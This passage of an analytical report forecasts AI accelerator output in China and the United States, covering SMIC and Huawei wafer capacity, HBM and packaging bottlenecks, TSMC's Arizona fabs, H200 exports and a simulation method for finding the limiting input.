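Other chips also need advanced wafers. At Epoch's figures of 137 mm² for a recent Huawei phone chip and a 70% yield, forty million phones a year would take about 10,000 wafers a month. Continuing to make the 950PR at 2026 volumes would take another 3,000. 3DTested reports that JP Morgan expects Cambricon to get 450,000 to 480,000 large dies in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* gives a 20% yield for the company's largest dies, and at that yield these would take about 2,500 wafers a month. China would therefore need around 24,000 advanced wafers a month for memory to remain Huawei's limit in 2028, and more if smaller designers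 expand.

Whether it will have them depends on whose estimate is right:

- Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative.
- KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* cites people who put China's output in early 2026 at less than 20,000, presumably a month, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. One of them described a further goal of 500,000 by 2030.
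- JP Morgan expected Huawei to get 800,000 to 850,000 dies of about 700 mm² from Chinese fabs in 2026, up from 600,000 to 650,000 in 2025.
- Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to process 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mainly for Ascend chips, with a yield of 30% by the end of the year, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. At that yield, a full year's wafers would produce about 2 million large dies, three times JP Morgan's figure.

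SemiAnalysis's estimates leave plenty of spare logic capacity, but JP Morgan's leave much less. On JP Morgan's estimates, if Huawei's logic supply grew by another third in 2027, it would be enough for about 760,000 working Ascend 950s, or perhaps twice that if JP Morgan did not allow for the better yield of small dies. Domestic HBM would be enough for 0.8 to 1.2 million, and the 950PR would also need some of the logic supply. Logic and HBM could therefore limit output to nearly the same level in 2027.

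JP Morgan estimates that it takes eight months to go from wafer to packaged Ascend, so accelerators finished in 2027 come from wafers started between May 2026 and April 2027. SemiAnalysis's capacity figures average about 58,000 wafers a month over that period. A forecaster who used the 80,000 expected for the end of 2027 would overestimate the year's logic supply by almost 40%.

Several reports suggest that advanced logic is scarce. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes manufacturing capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design. TrendForce expects limited capacity to hold back Cambricon, and says that SMIC's most stable process is still the older N+2. The Ascend 950 and 960 use the newer N+3, so their yields may be lower than the calculation above assumes.

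SMIC's financial results are weaker evidence because they cover the whole company and don't show how full its 7 nm lines are. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices. Revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter. But *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that the unexpected demand was for power, controller and specialty memory chips, which foundries mostly make on older lines.

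### New logic capacity

Some new capacity is coming from outside SMIC. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has begun 7 nm production and may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. If Huawei got 3,000 of those wafers a month, they would cover more than a third of the number it needs to match its domestic HBM supply in 2028.

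Huawei's own fabs are harder to assess. In 2025, Patel and colleagues described several fabs that they believed Huawei owned and operated, and cited reporting that the fabs' combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026. Huawei had become the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment, spending $7.3 billion in 2024. 3DTested doubted that a Huawei fab could yet make chips good enough for data centres. These fabs probably belong in the high estimate for 2027 but not in the central one.

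The quickest way to free more wafers for AI chips would be for Huawei to make fewer phones. Patel and colleagues point out that this wouldn't leave China short of phones, because Chinese brands such as Xiaomi can still have phone chips made at TSMC. By the figures above, halving Huawei's phone output would free about 5,000 wafers a month.

New fabs need tools, and Pan and Baptista report that some of SMIC's equipment orders now take more than 24 months to arrive. A machine ordered in December 2026 would therefore arrive at the end of 2028. Allowing the eight months that JP Morgan gives for production, its first wafers would become accelerators in the second half of 2029. Most of the tools for 2028 must already be installed or on order, but China still has about a year to order the tools that will determine its logic output in 2030.

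The optimistic 2030 case would need far more logic than any of the 2027 or 2028 scenarios. Even if 70% of dies worked instead of 35%, Huawei would need 40,000 to 60,000 wafers a month for Ascends. That is at least half of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to have at the end of 2027, before counting phones or Cambricon. If China met its target of 500,000 additional wafers, it would have spare logic capacity. But its memory industry could easily come closer to its target than its logic industry does, in which case logic would limit output.

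### How much memory can Huawei cut?

Huawei can also make logic the bottleneck sooner by putting less HBM in each chip. It could have 270 million GB of HBM in 2028, and the amount per chip below which logic would limit output depends on how many logic wafers are used for Ascends.

| Logic wafers a month for Ascends | Logic ceiling in 2028, H100e | Logic is the limit if chips use less than |
|---|---|---|
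| 5,000 | 0.6 million | 450 GB per H100e |
| 10,000 | 1.2 million | 225 GB per H100e |
| 20,000 | 2.4 million | 110 GB per H100e |
| 40,000 | 4.8 million | 55 GB per H100e |

The planned 2028 chips use about 270 GB of memory per H100e, compared with 190 GB for the 96 GB version of the 950DT and 80 GB for Nvidia's H100. With 20,000 logic wafers a month, Huawei could more than double its output by cutting memory per H100e by more than half before logic became the limit. As with the 950PR, the extra H100e would be less useful for generating answers. With 5,000 wafers a month, logic would be the limit even without a redesign.

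Huawei has shown some flexibility in its designs. According to Peddie (2026), *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, the company split the 960 into two versions in September and brought the training version forward by three quarters, to early 2027, while admitting that supply could not keep up with demand. An earlier launch doesn't increase the supply of memory, and if the early 960 needs as much HBM as Epoch assumes, making it instead of 96 GB 950DTs would reduce the total H100e that Huawei could produce from a given amount of HBM.

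Logic, packaging or a lack of buyers would probably limit output of chips with ordinary memory before the memory itself did. A million 950PRs a year need 128 million GB. If a wafer of ordinary DRAM yields three times as many GB as CXMT's HBM wafers do in 2026, that takes about 14,000 wafers a month, or 4% of the capacity that Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have by the end of the year. Huawei would have to outbid phone and PC makers for this DRAM. The chips would also compete with HBM-based accelerators for logic wafers.

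### Is packaging a strength or a bottleneck?

Sources disagree about Chinese packaging. Epoch calls it a relative strength because companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience and can still import many of the tools. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes access to CoWoS-type packaging as severely constrained, and Tom's Hardware says it remains out of reach for China. The brokerage Bernstein thought packaging and foundry capacity were probably both bottlenecks in 2025. Nobody seems to have published estimates of China's packaging capacity in wafers per month, as they have for TSMC.

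Huawei's output gives a rough minimum for China's packaging capacity. The 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch expects in 2026 contain about 1,400 square metres of logic silicon. A million Ascend 960s in 2028 would contain about 1,600, so existing lines could almost package them. The optimistic 2030 case needs 16,000 to 24,000 square metres, 11 to 17 times as much as in 2026. TSMC's packaging capacity will have grown about sevenfold in the three years to the end of 2026, a rate that would produce 13-fold growth in four years. Chinese packagers would have to expand about as fast as TSMC, with restricted access to some tools.

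Yield is the more immediate concern. Epoch points out that Huawei's roadmap depends mostly on larger dies and more dies per package, since SMIC's process will barely improve before 2028. If 80% of today's packages work and the next generation has twice as many parts to attach, only 64% would work at the same success rate per part. Output would fall by a fifth, even if the packaging lines had spare capacity.

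### Assuming generous volumes

A forecaster who only wants to compare China with Nvidia can avoid most of these uncertainties. In McGuire's high case, Huawei's production rises from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027, while Nvidia's grows by only 50% a year, slower than in 2025. Huawei's output still falls from 5% to 2% of Nvidia's in computing power. By McGuire's calculation, even if Huawei's production increased a hundredfold by 2027, it would be less than half of Nvidia's.

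The method is to set every uncertain number to favour the opposite conclusion. If the original conclusion still holds, readers do not have to settle whether memory or logic is the limit. Epoch does the same when it supposes that Huawei smuggles ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, which would raise Huawei's output to 11 million H100e, about 11% of Nvidia's. The scenario adds only HBM, but that output would also require around 90,000 logic wafers a month at the yields used above, so the estimate is probably too high.

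McGuire's high case is a poor guide to how much compute China will have. Four million Ascend 950s in 2027 would be about 2 million H100e, three to five times what domestic HBM would support. A policymaker who wants to know how many AI systems Chinese companies could run needs a central estimate, which depends on the binding input.

### Could Chinese supply meet Chinese demand?

Bernstein forecasts that China's domestic production capacity will exceed its total demand in 2028, according to Forkast. A forum post by gotodistance in *Chinese semiconductor thread II* gives figures that appear to come from the same forecast. It puts Chinese supply at $19 billion in 2026, $39 billion in 2027 and $91 billion in 2028, when demand would be $88 billion. JP Morgan expects shipments of Chinese AI chips to rise from about 1 million in 2025 to 5 million in 2028, according to ProPakistani's *China Overcomes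 US Sanctions With Local Chip Shipments to Hit 5 Million*. The two forecasts agree for 2028 if the average chip sells for about $18,000.

JP Morgan's total of five million chips could be consistent with Epoch's 1 million H100e, but only if many of the chips are small and most are no faster than half an H100. Epoch's assumptions give all Chinese designers together about 390 million GB of usable HBM in 2028, enough for 4 million accelerators with 96 GB each or 1.4 million with the 270 GB planned for Huawei's. The total could reach five million if some chips used ordinary memory instead of HBM.

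Bernstein may also have paid too little attention to memory. An earlier version of its forecast attributed the growth of Chinese suppliers to better chips and the rapid expansion of 7 nm capacity. It named foundries and packaging as the bottlenecks of 2025, but not HBM. If the later forecast also estimates supply from logic chip production, it has the same weakness that made logic-based forecasts for 2026 far too high.

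The conclusion also depends on how demand is defined. Bernstein compares Chinese supply with expected spending by Chinese customers, while Epoch and McGuire compare it with Nvidia's output. Both conclusions could be correct, because American cloud companies invest about seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. McGuire argues that Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they can't get enough chips. If so, they would buy more as supply grew, and a forecast that holds demand at $88 billion would predict the end of the shortage too early.

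## What limits the United States, which designs most AI chips but makes few of them?

The United States needs two forecasts because American companies buy from factories around the world, whereas China has to rely mostly on its own. The first forecast covers accelerators made entirely on American soil, whose output will stay close to zero until at least 2028 because the country lacks the packaging and HBM stages. The second covers accelerators made anywhere for American companies, whose output is limited by how much of the world's scarce supply of 3 nm wafers and HBM those companies can secure.

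### Logic from Arizona

TSMC's first fab in Phoenix has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024. That process suits Nvidia's Blackwell, but Rubin needs 3 nm. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) lists 3 nm production at the second fab in the second half of 2027, followed by 2 nm and its successor, A16, at the third by the end of the decade. The fifth fab, where construction began on 4 December, has no public production date.

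These dates have moved in both directions. TSMC (2022) planned to start 3 nm production in Arizona in 2026. The date later slipped to 2028. Focus Taiwan reported in January 2026 that TSMC had brought it forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner. By October the target was the third quarter of 2027. A forecaster should allow for an error of at least a year either way in an unopened fab's start date.

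Arizona also runs several years behind Taiwan. TSMC says it gives Taiwan priority for each new process because production has to work closely with its research teams there. Its 3 nm process will reach Arizona almost five years after it entered production in Taiwan. The gap for 2 nm may be shorter. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that equipment was due to enter the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and the third in September 2027. If the third fab takes as long as the second to go from equipment to production, it could start production in mid-2028.

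The size of the investment is a poor guide to output this decade. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts TSMC's American plans at $265 billion and 12 factories, including packaging plants. But according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026), construction under the earlier $165 billion plan already extended beyond 2030. When an analyst asked for a schedule in July, TSMC's C.C. Wei said it would depend on the market. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona* says that about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below will be in Arizona, but only once all the announced fabs are complete.

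AI chips also have to share the first fab. Apple says it will get more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026. If they average 50 to 100 mm², they will take roughly 7,000 to 15,000 wafers a month. TSMC's original 2020 plan was for 20,000 a month, which would leave at least 5,000 for other customers. If all 5,000 went to Blackwell and each wafer yielded 40 good dies, they would supply 1.2 million accelerators a year. That is about a fifth of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make worldwide, so a lack of logic capacity does not explain why American production is near zero.

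### Packaging and memory by year

TSMC's first American packaging plants will not "complete the domestic AI supply chain", contrary to what TSMC said when it announced them in March 2025, because TSMC doesn't make HBM. They are also behind the fabs. TSMC began early construction on the first packaging plant only in 2026 and has not said when it will open.

Amkor, an American packaging company, may start production first. In 2025 it said its own Arizona plant would open in early 2028. Chen (2026), in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*, reports that Amkor and TSMC have since agreed to expand advanced packaging there together. Intel already has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico, but as of March it had not begun mass production using its EMIB technique, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP),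 a Washington think tank.

SK Hynix announced in 2024 that a plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, would start mass-producing HBM in the second half of 2028. It is a packaging plant, so the DRAM dies would still come from South Korea. Micron expected its first new fab in Idaho to start making DRAM in 2027, and it also plans to package HBM in the United States.

| Year | Logic for AI chips, from TSMC | Advanced packaging | HBM | Missing stage |
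|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4 nm | Intel only; TSMC and Amkor building | None in volume | HBM, and packaging for Nvidia's chips |
| 2027 | 4 nm; first 3 nm wafers from the third quarter | As in 2026 | DRAM from Idaho, but not yet HBM stacks | As in 2026 |
| 2028 | 4 nm and 3 nm; possibly first 2 nm | Amkor starts | SK Hynix starts late in the year | HBM for most of the year |
| 2029–30 | 4 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm | Amkor; probably TSMC | SK Hynix; possibly Micron | None entirely, but HBM volumes may be small |

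Even if every company keeps to its schedule, as the table assumes, few accelerators with American-assembled HBM would be ready before 2029, because roughly eight weeks pass between packaging and sale. The bottleneck in 2029 and 2030 is hard to predict, because the companies have published opening dates but few figures for how many packages or stacks the plants will make.

### What it means to package Arizona's wafers in Taiwan

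TSMC has sent Blackwell wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging. The finished accelerators contain logic made in the United States, but they would count as Taiwanese output if production were assigned by place of final assembly. They also need imported HBM and the same Taiwanese packaging lines as every other Blackwell. When packaging is the binding input worldwide, as it was in early 2025, extra wafers from Arizona don't increase total output. They do when logic is scarce, so the 3 nm fab should matter more than the 4 nm one.

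The Arizona fab also does not free the United States from relying on Taiwan for accelerators. If shipments from Taiwan stopped in 2027, Arizona could keep making dies, but Nvidia could not package large numbers of them into Blackwells or Rubins in the United States. Amkor's plant would change that if South Korea could still ship HBM. The United States can already make AI chips in large numbers if only the logic has to be American, but it will make almost none before late 2028 if the HBM has to be American too.

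### How companies share the world's supply

American companies don't need any of these plants to obtain accelerators, as long as foreign suppliers keep selling to them. Forecasting how many they can get requires multiplying the world supply of each input in the minimum formula by the companies' share of it.

Suppose the world has enough HBM for 10 million accelerators and enough 3 nm wafers for 11 million. A group of companies with 80% of the HBM and 70% of the wafers would have enough HBM for 8 million accelerators but enough wafers for only 7.7 million. Wafers would limit this group even though HBM is scarcer worldwide. The group could make more accelerators by trading some of its HBM for wafers, but contracts often make that difficult.

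Companies arrange their supply of wafers and memory long before production. According to IFP, large customers begin discussing advanced wafer capacity with TSMC two to three years ahead, and some prepay. Customers and HBM makers negotiate volumes and prices six to twelve months ahead. Some memory contracts now last longer. The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi* mentions a multi-year HBM4 deal between Nvidia and SK Hynix, and Patel said in March that Nvidia was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers.

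Fabs may have no capacity left to sell even before they open. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) cites Taiwanese press reports that four of TSMC's American fabs were fully booked in March, when only one of them was making chips.

### Nvidia ordered early and Google ordered late

Nvidia committed to 3 nm wafers well before Google or Amazon. Patel says the company signed orders it could not cancel or return, and may have paid deposits. TSMC also checked whether Nvidia had secured enough memory and circuit boards to use the wafers, which reduced the risk that the chips would go unfinished. Delays to rival chips made Google and Amazon seem less certain customers. Patel's interviewer, citing SemiAnalysis figures from memory, put Nvidia's share of 3 nm capacity in 2027 at over 70%.

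IFP reports that Nvidia also booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers of CoWoS packaging for 2026, which IFP describes as more than half of TSMC's output. But TSMC could package only about a million wafers that year according to the capacity estimates Epoch AI uses, so Nvidia's share would be closer to 80%. Either the booking figure or the capacity estimate may be wrong, or some of the work may go to other packaging companies.

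In the third quarter of 2025, Patel's firm saw planned production of Google's TPU accelerators increase several times in six weeks, largely to supply Anthropic. Demand for Google's own AI products then rose sharply, and Google asked TSMC for still more chips. TSMC replied that it was sold out and could offer perhaps 5 to 10% more for 2026, but would work on supplying more in 2027. Patel pieced this account together from supply-chain data and is unsure of it. IFP separately cites a report that TSMC could not give Google all the packaging it wanted in late 2025.

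TSMC denies that it favours some customers over others, but Chiam and colleagues call it a "kingmaker" and say it clearly gives AI companies priority over makers of consumer electronics. Patel says TSMC would rather supply conventional processors than AI chips, because it expects steadier growth from them. On this account, Amazon can get wafers for its Graviton processors more easily than for its Trainium accelerators. Paying more may not move a late customer up the queue, although IFP cites reports of customers offering twice the normal price.

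Google's late request matters much more to Google than to the United States. Nvidia sells most of its chips to American cloud companies, including Google, which has been buying Nvidia's accelerators because it cannot get enough TPUs. If a wafer goes to Nvidia instead of Google, the chips made from it will often still end up in the United States, and sometimes in Google's own data centres.

The national total depends more on how many accelerators go abroad, and estimates of that differ widely. IFP puts about 75% of the world's AI compute in the United States, while Epoch AI has assumed the country has half of the world's AI power capacity. If the world makes about 33 million H100e in 2026, the American share would be 25 million at 75% and 16 million at half, before accounting for any delays in powering them. That gap is as large as many of the disagreements over wafers and memory.

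### When do chips for China displace American ones?

In January 2026, a month after approving sales of the H200 to China, the Trump administration issued a rule that requires exporters to certify that these sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users. IFP's report proposes a way to test this. New production for China displaces American supply if three conditions hold:

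1. The Chinese and American orders need at least one of the same inputs.
2. That input is in short supply.
3. An American customer would otherwise have received the chips made with it.

The first condition isn't obviously met, because the H200 is an older chip that uses 4 nm logic, while Rubin uses 3 nm. Nvidia therefore can't turn an H200 wafer into Rubins. For this reason, IFP distinguishes between chips that use the same part and chips whose parts come from the same machines.

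| Input to the H200 | American chips that compete for it | How directly |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3e in stacks of eight dies | Nvidia's B200, Google's TPU v7 | Same part |
| DRAM wafers for HBM | Rubin | Same process at SK Hynix and Micron, but not at Samsung |
| 4 nm logic wafers | Blackwell | Same machines with different settings |
| Tools that TSMC could convert to 3 nm | Rubin, TPU v7, Trainium3 | 85–90% of tools in common, but conversion takes time |
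| CoWoS-S packaging | TPU v7 | Same process; Blackwell's CoWoS-L shares only some equipment |

The H200 competes most directly with the B200. An H200 has six HBM3e stacks and a B200 has eight, so 100,000 H200s use as many stacks as 75,000 B200s. Each B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic as an H200. IFP calculates that American customers lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains from each H200 made for China.

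IFP argues that the second condition holds because customers had booked nearly all 3 nm wafers, HBM and advanced packaging for 2026. But the 1.7 ratio applies only if HBM3e supply is what limits B200 production. Otherwise the memory saved by cancelling H200s would go unused. IFP calls its figures the maximum possible trade-off. Memory was scarce enough in 2026 to make a trade-off that large plausible, but the loss could be smaller.

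Nvidia's behaviour is the best evidence for the third condition. It made about 250,000 new H200s early in the year, then reportedly stopped in March while it waited for the Chinese government to approve imports, and moved the capacity to Rubin. The two chips use different logic processes and different generations of HBM, so Nvidia can't have just put the same parts into another product. The switch supports the argument that production for China competes with production for Americans, but it doesn't show how many Rubins Nvidia gives up for each H200 it makes.

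Some of the displaced B200s would also have gone to customers outside the United States. If 75% would have stayed in the United States, the American loss falls from 1.7 to about 1.3 times China's gain, and if half would have stayed, it falls to 0.85 times. The United States loses more than China gains only if it would have received at least 59% of the displaced chips. Its share of those chips could be higher than its share of all compute, since American cloud companies are the ones with large unfilled orders.

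### Chips already in stock, and other replies

Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Exporting them uses no new wafers, memory or packaging, so it reduces American supply only if American customers would otherwise have bought them. IFP finds weak public evidence that they would have. Worldwide sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Blackwell.

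But demand for H200s that are already running is strong. Their typical rental price rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025. One likely reason companies rented H200s but bought few new ones is that a buyer with limited power gets more compute by installing Blackwells.

Price makes the test harder to apply. Chinese customers were reportedly offered the H200 at $27,000, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 from American online sellers, but some large buyers may pay as little as $17,000 to $19,000. IFP would count an export as displacement if even one American customer wanted the chip at the Chinese price and could not get it. That standard may suit an export rule, but a forecaster needs to know how many such customers there are.

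Nvidia's stock would also cover most of the exports the rule allows. The rule limits exports of each chip to half the amount shipped to customers in the United States, and IFP estimates that limit at about 787,500 H200s. If Nvidia still had all 700,000 H200s in its reported stock, it would need to make only 87,500 more to reach the limit, and it had already made 250,000 by March. IFP notes that Nvidia's plan to restart production suggests either that its stock was smaller than reported or that it meant to keep some for American customers.

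Amkor packaged H200s for China, which left more of TSMC's own packaging lines for American customers. This also weakens the argument as it applies to packaging, but not to memory or logic. Nobody has published how much Amkor can package, or whether it could have used the same lines for American chips.

Even if Chinese orders encourage suppliers to expand, as a defender of the exports could also argue, the new capacity would come too late to help in 2026. IFP reports that new HBM fabs at SK Hynix and Micron will not reach mass production until 2027 at the earliest, and that Samsung is expanding mainly for HBM4, which the H200 can't use.

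Even on IFP's assumptions, the losses so far are small compared with total production. The 250,000 new H200s would have displaced about 190,000 B200s (430,000 H100e), or 2% of the computing power that Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2026. If Nvidia made a million new H200s for China instead of using its stock, the loss would be about 7%.

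## How can a forecast identify the limiting input for a given year?

A forecaster seldom knows the supply of any input precisely enough to be certain which one is limiting. The procedure below therefore gives each input a probability of being the limit by applying the minimum formula to many possible versions of the year.

1. Fix the country, the year and the unit.
2. List every input, including those that currently look plentiful.
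3. Find the months in which the year's accelerators use each input, and add up the supply over those months.
4. Add stockpiles and subtract other uses.
5. Convert each supply into accelerators, for every design that producers could make in time.
6. Give each uncertain number a range, and link the numbers that are likely to move together.
7. Simulate the year thousands of times, recording the lowest ceiling each time.
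8. Report how often each input is lowest, which comes second, and what more of each would add.
9. Decide in advance how to score the forecast.

The unit being forecast determines which inputs to list. A forecast of the H100e running in China at the end of 2027, for example, has to include power, imports and chips from earlier years. SiliconANGLE describes AI infrastructure as a chain from HBM and packaging through network equipment to electricity, a finished site and capital. Inputs that cannot replace each other, such as 3 nm and 5 nm wafers, need separate entries.

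### Matching supply to the right months

An accelerator sold in early March uses HBM and packaging capacity from eight weeks earlier, in early January. Epoch AI gives this lag a range of 8 to 16 weeks for HBM and 6 to 10 weeks for packaging. For logic, it uses a lag of ten weeks from when the foundry ships the finished wafer, or 16 weeks from fabrication.

The right lag depends on what the supply data measure. TSMC's revenue records wafers as they ship, so a ten-week lag fits. Packaging estimates measure how much work the lines can take on, so the lag starts when an accelerator enters the line. The CXMT figures count wafers at the start of production, so Epoch allows a five-month lag in its Huawei model.

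Capacity estimates usually give the monthly rate at the end of a year. If capacity grows in a straight line, the supply behind a year's accelerators is

supply = 12 × [C₀ + (C₁ − C₀) × (½ − L)]

where C₀ and C₁ are the monthly rates at the start and end of the year, and L is the lag in years. For CoWoS in 2025, the midpoints are 37,500 and 70,000 wafers a month. With an eight-week lag, the formula gives about 585,000 wafers, within the 580,000 to 625,000 that Epoch AI uses. Multiplying the year-end rate by 12 would give 840,000, more than 40% too many. The same shortcut would overestimate 2026 by about a quarter, because packaging capacity is growing more slowly.

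The formula assumes that capacity was already growing at the same pace just before the year began. If the lag is several months, or growth has changed sharply, adding up the months one at a time is safer.

### Counting stockpiles once

A stockpile raises the production ceiling only for the inputs it contains. Spare HBM raises the memory ceiling, and unpackaged dies raise the logic ceiling. Finished accelerators count toward the previous year's production, though they can still add to installed compute. In January 2026, Nvidia held $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones, in addition to raw materials. Epoch assumes that about 70% of the unfinished chips had reached packaging.

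The lag already accounts for normal work in progress. Accelerators sold in January 2026 went into packaging in November 2025, and the supply window for 2026 includes that November. A forecaster who treats half-packaged chips on 1 January as a stockpile therefore counts them twice. The stockpile should include only what producers held when the window opened. Epoch avoided a similar error with AMD, whose unfinished chips at the end of 2025 were mostly sold in early 2026.

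Producers may also save part of a stockpile for later. Unless there is good evidence of their plans, the forecast should include a separate range for the share they use this year.

### When producers can choose between designs

The minimum formula covers a single design. When two designs share an input, the forecaster has to divide it between them. Bernstein, DeCroix and Wang, in *Incentives and Commonality in a Decentralized Multi-Product Assembly System*, study two products that each need one part of their own and one common part. The producer supplies the more profitable product first:

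- Output of the more profitable product is the smallest of its own part, the common part and demand.
- Output of the other product is the smallest of its own part, whatever remains of the common part, and demand.

Huawei's position in 2027 is similar. The 950DT and 950PR use the same logic dies, but the 950DT needs HBM and the 950PR needs slower memory. Suppose domestic HBM allows 1 million 950DTs, the middle of the range calculated earlier, and Huawei makes those first. Suppose it also has buyers and memory for 750,000 950PRs. JP Morgan's estimates imply enough logic dies for 760,000 Ascends, or perhaps twice that, while SemiAnalysis's imply more than enough for all 1.75 million.

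| Logic supply, in Ascends | 950DTs | Limit on 950DTs | 950PRs | All Ascends | Limit on all Ascends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 million | 0.76 million | Logic | None | 0.76 million | Logic |
| 1.52 million | 1 million | HBM | 0.52 million | 1.52 million | Logic |
| Plenty | 1 million | HBM | 0.75 million | 1.75 million | HBM, and demand for the 950PR |

If the three rows are equally likely, there is a two-thirds chance that HBM limits the number of 950DTs and a two-thirds chance that logic limits the total number of Ascends. CXMT is therefore the most important company to watch when forecasting chips for generating answers, and SMIC is the most important when forecasting all Ascends. The equal odds are only for illustration, and the example leaves out packaging and smuggled memory.

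### Why averages mislead

Suppose the invented country is forecasting how many new accelerators it will have running next year. Logic still allows 1.2 million and power 1.0 million. Memory now depends on a new HBM line, and allows 0.3 million if the line fails or 1.1 million if it works. Packaging allows 0.7 million if some machines arrive late or 1.1 million if they all arrive on time. Each of these outcomes has a 50% chance, and the memory and packaging outcomes are independent, so the four cases below are equally likely.

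| Memory ceiling | Packaging ceiling | Output | Lowest | Second lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 million | 0.7 million | 0.3 million | Memory | Packaging |
| 0.3 million | 1.1 million | 0.3 million | Memory | Power |
| 1.1 million | 0.7 million | 0.7 million | Packaging | Power |
| 1.1 million | 1.1 million | 1.0 million | Power | Memory and packaging, tied |

Average output over the four cases is 0.575 million accelerators. The average ceilings are 0.7 million for memory, 0.9 million for packaging, 1.0 million for power and 1.2 million for logic, so a forecaster who used the lowest average would overestimate output by 22%. The forecaster would also miss that memory is the limit in only half the cases, and that packaging and power are each the limit in a quarter.

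The error arises because output falls all the way to 0.3 million if the HBM line fails, but packaging or power keeps it below 1.1 million if the line works. The average of the lowest ceiling can never be higher than the lowest of the average ceilings, so a forecast built from central estimates will tend to be too high even if every estimate is unbiased.

Project managers know this problem as merge bias. A project that needs several tasks finishes only when the last one does. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of two tests that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%, and with a third test at the same odds, the chance that all three do is 22%. Druker (2010) notes that the bias appears even when each task is as likely to run early as late.

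If three independent inputs each allow a normally distributed number of accelerators, with a mean of 1 million and a standard deviation of 200,000, the lowest of the three limits will average about 830,000. With four such inputs, the lowest will average about 790,000. Adding inputs to the model therefore lowers the forecast even when none of them looks scarce.

### What more of each input would add

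In project planning, a task's risk criticality is the share of simulations in which it determines the finish date. As a further test, GAO's *Prioritizing Risks* recommends removing one risk, rerunning the simulation and seeing how much the finish date improves. In its house-building example, removing the risk of an incomplete design saves 22 days, and removing the next most important risk saves 9.

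Applied to the invented country, the test means removing the limit on one input at a time:

| Limit removed | Average output | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.575 million | – |
| Memory | 0.85 million | 275,000 |
| Packaging | 0.65 million | 75,000 |
| Power | 0.60 million | 25,000 |
| Logic | 0.575 million | None |
| Memory and packaging | 1.0 million | 425,000 |

Packaging and power are the limit equally often, but removing the packaging limit adds three times as much production because the next limit is further above it. Removing the memory and packaging limits together adds more than the sum of the gains from removing each alone. The average gain from a small addition depends only on how often that input is the limit. Enough extra memory for 10,000 accelerators would add 5,000 on average, because memory is the limit half the time, while enough extra packaging or power for 10,000 would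 add 2,500.

GAO also warns that the tasks most often responsible for a delay may not be the riskiest ones, because something else may be delaying them. For example, memory and logic could both run short because ASML delivered too few EUV machines. A forecaster can test this in the same way, by removing the ASML delay and running the simulation again.

### When shortages come together

The calculations so far assume that the HBM line and the packaging machines succeed or fail independently. The results change if one event affects both. The odds for each input are the same in every row below.

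| Memory and packaging outcomes | Average output | Memory is lowest | Packaging is lowest | Power is lowest | Gain from removing the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always opposite | 0.50 million | 50% | 50% | Never | 350,000 |
| Independent | 0.575 million | 50% | 25% | 25% | 275,000 |
| Always the same | 0.65 million | 50% | Never | 50% | 200,000 |

Average output is highest when the shortages coincide, because a packaging shortage doesn't reduce output further in a year when memory is already short. But ending only the memory shortage then raises output least, since packaging is short in the same years. The range of outcomes is also widest, with none between 0.3 million and 1.0 million.

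Both kinds of link exist in practice. Tighter export controls could cut both China's supply of smuggled HBM and its supply of tools for logic fabs. Competition for a fixed number of EUV machines can push memory and logic output in opposite directions, because a machine that goes to a memory maker is not available to a foundry.

Forecasters rarely have enough data to measure these correlations. GAO suggests modelling the shared causes instead. In each simulated year, the forecaster would decide once whether export controls tighten and, if they do, lower every supply that depends on them. For EUV, the forecaster would draw one number for total machine deliveries and divide it between logic and memory. This avoids guessing a correlation for each pair of inputs and prevents the simulation from giving the same machine to both industries.

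### Suppliers plan around one another

Suppliers' decisions create another link. TSMC sizes its packaging lines to the wafers it expects to make, and separate companies have the same reason to watch one another's plans. Two studies of assembled products model this:

- *Capacity Games in Assembly Systems with Uncertain Demand*, by Wang and Gerchak (2003), considers companies that each build capacity for one part before they know demand. If the assembler sets the prices of the parts, the number of suppliers does not affect how well the system performs. If the suppliers set their own prices, it performs worse as their number grows.
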